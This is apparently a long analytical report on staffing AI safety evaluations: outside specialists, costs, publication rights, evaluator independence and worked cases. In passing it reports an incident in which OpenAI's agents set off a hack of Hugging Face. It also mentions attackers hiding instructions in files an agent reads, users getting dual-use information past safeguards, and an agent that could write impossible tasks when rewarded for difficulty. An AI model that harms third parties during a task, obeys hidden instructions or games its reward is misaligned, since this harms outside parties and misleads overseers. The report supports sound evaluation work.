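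These findings apply only partly to safety evaluations. The projects were academic research that ran for years. An evaluation is shorter and has one client and a fixed product, which should make coordination easier. But confidentiality rules, which most university projects don't have, can prevent a specialist from seeing a transcript or asking a colleague for advice. The studies also relied largely on researchers' own accounts of what they had achieved, and they did not assign projects at random, so the projects with more universities may have been harder to begin with.

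If the pattern holds, a virologist on the developer's staff will be easier to work with than an equally good one at a university. But the developer gives up the independence of an outside specialist, so it should decide whether independence or ease of collaboration matters more for its safety claim.

Different disciplines also use the same words differently. To a clinician, a validated test is one that studies have shown to work. A machine learning engineer may hear "validated" and think of the validation set, the part of the data used to tune a model. The two could leave a meeting with different ideas of what they had agreed to.

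The word "positive" can cause a more dangerous misunderstanding. In medicine, a positive result usually means that the test found the problem, but an engineer who writes a program to pass safe replies might call a pass positive. If the engineer then reports 2% false positives, meaning unsafe replies that passed, the clinician may think the program flagged safe replies by mistake and see no reason for concern. Writing "unsafe replies that passed" avoids the confusion. A one-page list of terms, which the engineer and clinician both check against a few real replies, takes perhaps an hour.

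### Delay and the pace of releases

A careful outside review can take longer than the gap between two models. Anthropic issued a risk report in August 2026. METR's reviews of two of its sections came out on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. Before either appeared, METR had published a summary of its pre-release test of a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. A review that takes this long can improve the next risk report but will often come too late to affect a model's release.

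Much of a specialist's work does not depend on the new model, so it can start before the model is ready. Suppose the contract and security checks take four weeks, writing the rubric takes three and grading takes one. Starting all of this when the model is ready would delay the release by eight weeks, but finishing everything except the grading beforehand would cut the delay to one week. The Forum likewise finds reviews of a test's design most valuable early on, while the developer can still change the design.

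A standing group of specialists saves more time because the developer doesn't have to recruit and vet people for every release. OpenAI, for example, has a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advise it on mental health and users' well-being. Long-standing advisers may come to share the developer's assumptions, so a team should occasionally send a sample of the work to someone new.

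### Six ways to use a specialist

The table is ordered roughly by how involved the specialist is in the developer's work, from least to most. The times are rough estimates for a medium-sized evaluation. Writing 100 good questions can take longer than grading 100 replies, even though it requires less access.

| Form of involvement | Specialist time | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
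| Advising on the definition | Hours | None | Bad questions and bad grading |
| Writing questions and rubrics | Days to weeks | None | Whether the test predicts real harm |
| Grading a sample | Days | The model's replies | Dangers that the questions don't cover |
| Probing the model | Days | The model, often without safeguards | How a real novice would get on |
| Reviewing the method | Days to weeks | Documents and transcripts | Errors that appear only when the test runs |
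| Running the whole test | Weeks to months | The model and supporting information | Whatever the developer does not share |

Advice on the definition is the best value on this list, because a wrong definition wastes everything the developer spends afterwards. A psychologist can read a two-page definition of manipulation in an afternoon, without access to the model. Having specialists write questions and grade a sample costs more, but the developer can reuse the questions on later models if it keeps them secret, and can reuse the grades to check new AI graders.

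OpenAI used expert probing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and they tried their own complete biological scenarios on it. They scored how useful its guidance was and how much it could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They also reported which steps it really helped with and which it only summarised. OpenAI included the results in its overall assessment of both products.

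Having experts probe a model is a cheap way to find dangers that nobody thought to put in a question set. It gives much weaker evidence about novices, because the experts have to imagine what a novice would do with the model's advice. Experts can be wrong about this, as those consulted for the laboratory trial were. Probing can therefore help a developer decide whether it needs an uplift study, but it can't replace one.

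Asking outsiders to review the method makes sense when they don't have the means to repeat the work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skill to do this, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results.

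METR (2025) was one of the reviewers and made 17 recommendations. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, stay within the agreed scope and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR counts eight as implemented in its table and describes a ninth as partly addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of questions about laboratory protocols. The test mattered because OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate errors to the model's training to give it practice on tasks closer to the test. The review led to these useful changes without requiring an outside team to train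 a model.

The review did less to establish what the results meant. METR asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally but did not share them or the reasons for them. A biologist on the review could have judged whether the test questions were realistic, but not whether these undisclosed thresholds were appropriate.

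Outsiders have the most control when they run the whole test. OpenAI gave several organisations early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards, and let them use their own methods. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, used its Virology Capabilities Test. The Forum warns that such assessments often take a lot of time and money, especially when the assessor has to develop new techniques.

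Poor access to data can raise the cost of outside specialists by prolonging their work. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. Before paying for a specialist's time, a developer should check that the transcripts are complete.

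A developer can also pay specialists to be heavily involved in only part of an evaluation. The Forum notes that assessors who repeat a developer's tests more commonly focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. If a chatbot scores just below the developer's limit on virology questions, an outside team may add more by repeating that one test than by repeating the other twenty.

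### Publication rights and conflicts of interest

Hiring specialists can also damage a developer's credibility if readers suspect that it paid for a good result or removed a bad one. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on an assessor's findings. This removes the most direct incentive to report a good result, but an assessor who wants to work for OpenAI again still has a reason to be agreeable.

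Developers have good reasons to want some control over publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Evaluators may also work for a competitor. Anthropic's answer is a three-level system, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

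| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

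SecureBio is at the first level. It has published a pilot review of the previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

The group that specialises in biology therefore needs Anthropic's approval to publish, unlike the group that specialises in AI. Anthropic generally justifies such limits by saying that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship. That is reasonable for a first project, but for now, readers who want to know whether a biologist agrees with Anthropic about biological weapons have to rely on a review that Anthropic must approve.

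Redactions can weaken a report even when the evaluator can publish its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the missing evidence. That is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot check.

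OpenAI's practice is less clear. METR (2026) reported in June that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. But in October 2026, OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. In the gpt-oss review, METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison between the published paper and a confidential draft. The comparison concerned the criteria for "High" capability, an issue on which METR was still dissatisfied. METR says that its conclusions did not change.

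Evaluators may also hold back without being asked. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. A contractual right to publish does not remove this pressure if the developer can choose someone else next time. Any company participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

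Funding can also raise doubts about an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from the big AI companies but, according to Clubic, accepts free access to their models. Critics such as former White House adviser David Sacks question METR's independence because it came out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic has ties.

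A developer that hires one virologist for a week can publish who paid, what the virologist saw and who approved the text, even if it can't create an independent fund. It can also agree before the work starts to let the virologist say publicly whether they accept the developer's conclusion. Such a statement need not reveal a trade secret or a dangerous detail.

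## Putting the tests and costs together

A "yes" on any of the four tests means that an evaluation needs outside help at a particular stage, not that a specialist should take over the whole evaluation. If only a virologist can grade answers about a dying cell culture, machine learning researchers should still choose the model's settings, build the harness and run the questions.

### From four answers to a staffing plan

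The full procedure has six steps.

1. Write down the safety claim, the decision that depends on it and the score that would change that decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends settling this threshold while designing the test, because disputes do much more damage at the final assessment.
2. Apply the four tests to the claim. Give a one-sentence reason for each answer, so that someone outside the team can disagree with it.
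3. For each yes, find the stage that needs help and the kind of specialist who can give it.
4. Choose the lightest form of involvement that covers that stage.
5. Pair the specialist with someone skilled in elicitation.
6. Decide what will prompt the team to repeat these steps.

The table gives starting points for steps 3 and 4.

| Reason for the yes | Stage that needs help | Who can help | Lightest form that is usually enough |
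|---|---|---|---|
| A law or regulator decides who takes part | Whichever stage the rule covers | Whoever the rule describes | Whatever the rule requires |
| Another field defines the construct | Stating the claim and defining the construct | A practitioner in that field | A few hours' advice on the written definition |
| Judging answers takes a specialist | Ground truth and grading | A domain specialist | Writing the rubric and grading a sample |
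| Nobody has validated the method | Choosing tasks and inferring a claim from the score | A statistician, trial designer or psychometrician | Reviewing the plan before anyone collects data |

When there are several candidates for the job, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests asking who is capable before asking who is suitable. The paper is about choosing between organisations, such as government institutes and AI companies, but the order works for individuals too. Capability includes knowledge of the risk and of the method, and suitability includes speed and independence. A team that looks for independence first may choose an auditor who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

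Specialists' time is expensive, so the team should fix the grading instructions before a specialist sees them. An engineer with a checklist can find many of the common faults, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of language models, cites a review of published grading guidelines in which 77% had at least one such fault.

The specialist also needs a precise job. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked people to oversee an AI that graded students' tests, and most participants started regrading the tests themselves. A developer that wants a clinician to check an AI grader could instead give the clinician 50 randomly chosen replies and the 50 with scores closest to the pass mark.

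The engineer should hide the AI's verdicts until the clinician has finished. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the evidence it had found. Jain and colleagues also got better results by combining AI and human ratings, based on the AI's confidence, than by using either alone.

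Pairing works best if each person learns some of the other's field. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about physical systems that contain machine learning. It recommends that machine learning researchers consider the whole system and that safety engineers account for what is distinctive about machine learning.

For the last step, it is usually better to repeat the procedure after a specific event than on a set date. The team might repeat it when the product gains a new tool or reaches a new kind of user, when a law takes effect, or when a model scores above the range that the last validation covered.

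### A cost comparison with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. A developer has to decide whether a model is safe to release. A wrong verdict costs $5 million on average, whether it means releasing a dangerous model or holding back a safe one. The developer's own team would be wrong 20% of the time, a specialist alone 14% of the time, partly because of under-elicitation, and a specialist paired with an elicitation engineer 8% of the time.

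| Staffing | Chance of a wrong verdict | Expected loss | Cost of outside help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | 20% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Specialist alone | 14% | $700,000 | $350,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Specialist and engineer | 8% | $400,000 | $430,000 | $830,000 |

The specialist alone saves $300,000 in expected losses but costs $350,000, so the developer would do better with its own team. The pair saves $600,000 for $430,000, a net gain of $170,000. In general,

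$$\text{net gain} = (e_0 - e_1)L - C$$

where $e_0$ is the error rate without help, $e_1$ is the error rate with it, $L$ is the cost of a wrong verdict and $C$ is the cost of the help. Changing any one of these far enough makes the in-house team the better choice.

| Assumption | Value used | The pair stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong verdict | $5 million | below about $3.6 million |
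| In-house error rate | 20% | below 16.6% |
| Pair's error rate | 8% | above 11.4% |
| Cost of the pair | $430,000 | above $600,000 |

The pair's error rate deserves the most suspicion, because a difference of 3.4 percentage points reverses the answer. To tell 8% from 11.4% reliably, the developer would need roughly 600 past verdicts that someone had later checked, which no developer is likely to have.

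A lighter arrangement may be better value than the full pair. Suppose the specialist only advises on the definition and grades a sample, the engineer runs the model, and together they cost $90,000 and reduce the error rate to 12%. The lower error rate saves $400,000, for a net gain of $310,000. Moving to the full pair would cost another $340,000 and save only another $200,000, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong verdict cost more than $8.5 million.

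A single error rate also doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Suppose the in-house team's 20% consists of 5% misses, which cost $17 million each, and 15% false alarms, which cost $1 million each. The expected loss is still $1 million. A pair that only reduced false alarms, to 3%, would have the same 8% error rate as before but would save just $120,000. A pair that only reduced misses, to 1%, would be wrong 16% of the time but would save $680,000. The developer should therefore ask which errors a specialist is likely to prevent.

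This kind of calculation works when a company can put a price on the harm, such as the cost of refunds or a delayed release. It fails for catastrophes because nobody knows how likely a wrong verdict is to contribute to one. If the chance of contributing to a $1 trillion pandemic is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of a wrong verdict rises by $100 million, which makes almost any specialist's fee look small. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected cost rises by only $1 million, which changes little.

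Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that organisations often multiply together small assumed chances of failure and then ignore the risk, which gives them a false sense of control. Averages are even less useful against deliberate attacks, because an attacker will look for the weakness that the test missed. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) points out that safety evaluation concerns the worst case, including behaviour under attack.

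No amount of money can make up for some harms, such as the death of a user, and much of the damage may fall on people whose losses don't appear in the developer's accounts. For safety claims about such harms, the developer should first set a minimum standard (for example, that graders catch 95% of unsafe replies) and then use costs only to choose between teams that can meet it.

### Four worked cases

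The four cases below need very different amounts of help.

| Case | Does a law decide who takes part? | Does another field define the construct? | Does judging answers take a specialist? | Is the method unproven? | Outside specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | No | No | No | Partly | A statistician, briefly |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Yes, under the EU Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | A virologist who knows biosecurity, and a trial designer |
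| Replies to people in crisis | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Partly | Two clinicians and a statistician |
| Lending assistant | Not yet | Yes | Mostly not | Partly | A lawyer and a statistician |

A software company wants to claim that its coding agent stays within the permissions a customer gives it. The customer's settings define what the agent may do, and a program can compare them with a log of every file the agent opened and every command it ran. The main work is turning vague rules into ones a program can check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which reviewed 80 benchmarks for AI agents, separates safety policies that set a general goal from those that state a verifiable rule. "Avoid risky changes" is a goal, and "write only in the project folder" is a rule.

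The company can generate test scenarios with a tool such as Bloom. In the workflow Anthropic describes, researchers specify the behaviour precisely and check that sample tests capture it before running the tests on a large scale. The elicitation engineer, who may already be on the team, should give the agent the same tools and long tasks that customers give it.

If the agent stays within its permissions in all 300 test runs, the true rate of violations could still be about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day would exceed its permissions about 100 times a day. A statistician can help choose the number of runs and compare the test tasks with logs from real use. The evaluation needs no domain specialist, but it would need a security tester if the company also claimed that the agent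 could resist attackers who hide instructions in the files it reads. A change to the claim should therefore prompt a review of which specialists are needed.

The developer of the chatbot in the virus example needs much more help, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to get some of it. Someone who knows biosecurity has to identify where novices fail, and a virologist has to grade explanations that the answer key doesn't list. One person may be able to do both. The engineer gives the model the tools and the number of attempts that a determined novice could get.

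A trial designer then has to decide whether an existing laboratory trial covers this model and these users. Thurnherr and colleagues discuss a similar case and expect an uplift study to need subject knowledge but little technical expertise and relatively little money. That looks optimistic given how much time and staff the trial by Hong and colleagues needed. If the developer can't afford another trial, it shouldn't claim that the model gives novices no meaningful help.

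It shouldn't rely on the model's ordinary refusals either. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both legitimate and harmful uses, despite the safeguards. A new model that scores above the last trial's range should prompt a review.

To evaluate replies to people in crisis, two clinicians should help write the definition and the rubric, then grade a sample that includes many conversations with suicidal and psychotic users. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while sharing a bias, so an emergency psychiatrist and a crisis-line psychologist might be a better choice than two colleagues from one clinic.

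AI can do much of the remaining work. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), AI-written rubrics matched individual clinicians' rankings at least as well as clinicians matched each other, at about a thousandth of the cost per rubric. Clinicians still had to define a correct answer in each case. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an AI grader against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison in which the best of five AI graders reproduced human ratings on only some of 11 criteria. For example, a grader might reliably detect whether a reply gave a crisis number but not whether it reinforced a delusion.

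The elicitation engineer should reproduce the ordinary product here, including long conversations. A statistician should make sure there are enough crisis conversations and that the claim is limited to the clinicians' verdicts unless the developer has evidence about what happened to users afterwards. Adding voice or memory to the chatbot should prompt a review.

Suppose a bank wants to claim that its lending assistant, which reads applications and recommends approval or refusal, doesn't discriminate. The rules don't yet settle who must test the assistant, but many countries have laws that define discrimination, so a lawyer should help write the definition used in the test.

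The choice of ground truth needs care too. Kroll and colleagues describe a US health care model that measured how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. A bank that scores its assistant against past loan decisions could make a similar mistake, because those decisions may have been unfair.

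A simple test avoids that problem and doesn't need a specialist to grade it. The team submits 1,000 applications twice, changing only the applicant's name to suggest a different ethnicity, and counts how often the recommendation changes. Suppose it changes in 40 pairs, of which 28 favour one group and 12 favour the other. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The net gap is 16 in 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points, and the lawyer can advise on what that means legally.

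This test would miss discrimination through other details, such as postcodes, so the lawyer and the statistician should help choose what to vary. The engineer should use the same prompts and documents as the bank's loan officers and submit some identical applications twice to see how often the recommendation changes at random. A bank that operates in the EU should review its plan well before the AI Act's duties for lending systems begin in December 2027.

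### Should specialists be everywhere or rare?

Some researchers would find this procedure too narrow. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that purely technical terms cannot properly describe either AI or safety. Dobbe sees safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system. Dobbe therefore wants social and organisational factors integrated throughout safety work rather than added on. Kroll and colleagues also think AI safety is as much a social, organisational and economic matter as safety in older industries.

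Specialists from outside machine learning have good examples of what a test of one component can miss. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences. Two fatal crashes followed. A developer makes a similar inference when it tests a chatbot on short questions and claims that it is safe in months-long conversations with lonely users.

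This view is right about stating claims, choosing what to measure and deciding how far a result applies. It is less convincing as a reason to involve outside disciplines at every stage. A sociologist would add little to a program that checks whether a coding agent wrote outside its folder. Kroll and colleagues' own evidence also suggests that a lack of knowledge is often not the main problem. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from the Challenger space shuttle's rubber seals before the shuttle exploded in 1986, but NASA didn't act on the risk. A specialist in a similar position needs the authority to stop a release more than they need other specialists.

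Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risks from hypothetical future AI, because these can distract from how harm arises in real systems. That is a reasonable concern about priorities. But evaluators have to consider harm that hasn't happened yet when they test whether a new chatbot would help someone make a virus, or when they test any product's safety before its release.

The opposite view is that generalists with strong AI models can do nearly all of this work. The best evidence for it comes from academic publishing. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of academic papers were better than those of well-paid experts by every measure they could construct. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, King and Worthington compared 134 human reviews with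 Claude Opus reviews of the same papers. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

Safety testing is moving in the same direction. *Petri*, an open-source tool, uses AI agents to hold simulated conversations with a model and do a first analysis of the transcripts, so a researcher can test an idea in minutes. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri in alignment assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

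These results justify asking a strong model to criticise a test plan before paying a statistician or a virologist to read it, but they don't show that the model will choose the right thing to measure. AI graders can also be least accurate on the answers that matter most. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, describes a study led by the University of Cambridge in which three AI models graded 761 undergraduate essays. The models' marks matched the examiners' degree class only about half the time, and they marked the best essays too low and the weakest too high. A safety grader with the same bias would rate a chatbot's most dangerous replies as less dangerous than they are.

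*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human direction helps when an AI agent builds a benchmark. The agent wrote ten tasks, had other models attempt them, and revised them over ten rounds. AI judges checked each version for validity, since an agent rewarded only for difficulty could write impossible tasks. Li and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 5, which had taken no part in building the benchmarks, on the best version from each run.

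| Human direction | Subject of the benchmark | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | Judging replies to peer reviewers | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Avoiding research ideas known to fail | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | Avoiding research ideas known to fail | 84.4 |

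Lower scores mean harder benchmarks, and the agent working alone also failed the validity checks more often. This is evidence against letting an AI agent choose what to measure. It is weaker evidence for using outside specialists, because the study tested direction from AI scientists. The agent also worked without direction in only one run, on a subject it chose itself, so part of the difference may come from the subject. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

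Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, offers a way to reconcile the two views. Automated attackers are better than people at searching a fixed list of harms, but they rarely detect that the list is incomplete. People who know a different setting are more likely to notice. Gaikwad compares this with research on bank security in the early 1990s. Cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics of their systems, but almost all cash machine fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedures.

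Gaikwad also gave a small open model 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into five other languages. None of the model's English replies were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 replies in the other languages were (9.3%). An AI classifier labelled the replies, so the exact rate is uncertain. The experiment took about two hours on a laptop and used no native speakers, which slightly weakens the case for outsiders. A machine learning researcher who thinks to test other languages can find some of the harms that English tests miss without outside help. But translation software loses slang, local euphemisms and political references, and a team would need native speakers to test those.

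For most evaluations, the team should spend specialists' hours on the definition, the missing cases and a sample of grades, and use models for the bulk of the work. Specialists' share of the work will probably shrink as tests show that AI graders are reliable on particular tasks.

### Signs of wrong staffing in a finished report

Evaluation reports often leave out the information needed to judge their staffing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. A gap in a report is therefore a reason to question the developer, but it doesn't prove the team was badly staffed.

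These signs suggest that a team had too little outside help:

- The report defines its key word only by the name of a dataset or a score. A practitioner may never have seen the definition.
- The task could require training, but the report doesn't state the graders' expertise. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) has a separate category for papers with this omission.
- The report gives one overall figure for agreement with experts and doesn't say how many unsafe replies the graders missed.
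- It treats "no significant difference" as proof of safety, without giving a confidence interval or the smallest effect the study could detect.
- Every test item is in English, but the claim covers users worldwide.

Other signs suggest that the team relied too heavily on specialists, or on the wrong ones:

- The report names many experts but not the model's exact version, tools, reasoning setting or budget. Probably nobody was responsible for elicitation.
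- Specialists graded answers that a program could have checked, such as whether an agent changed a file.
- The pilot showed that generalists caught nearly all the unsafe replies with few false alarms, but specialists graded everything anyway.
- A dozen virologists wrote and graded the questions, and the report offers no evidence that a high score predicts what a novice could do. One of those places should have gone to a trial designer.
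- The work took so long that the developer had replaced the model before the results appeared, although most of the preparation didn't depend on that model.

If a report gives a failure rate but doesn't explain why the model failed, a reader can ask for ten failed transcripts with the team's explanation of each. Refusals and software crashes that the team counted as inability suggest that it lacked an elicitation engineer, while defensible answers that it marked wrong suggest that it lacked a specialist.
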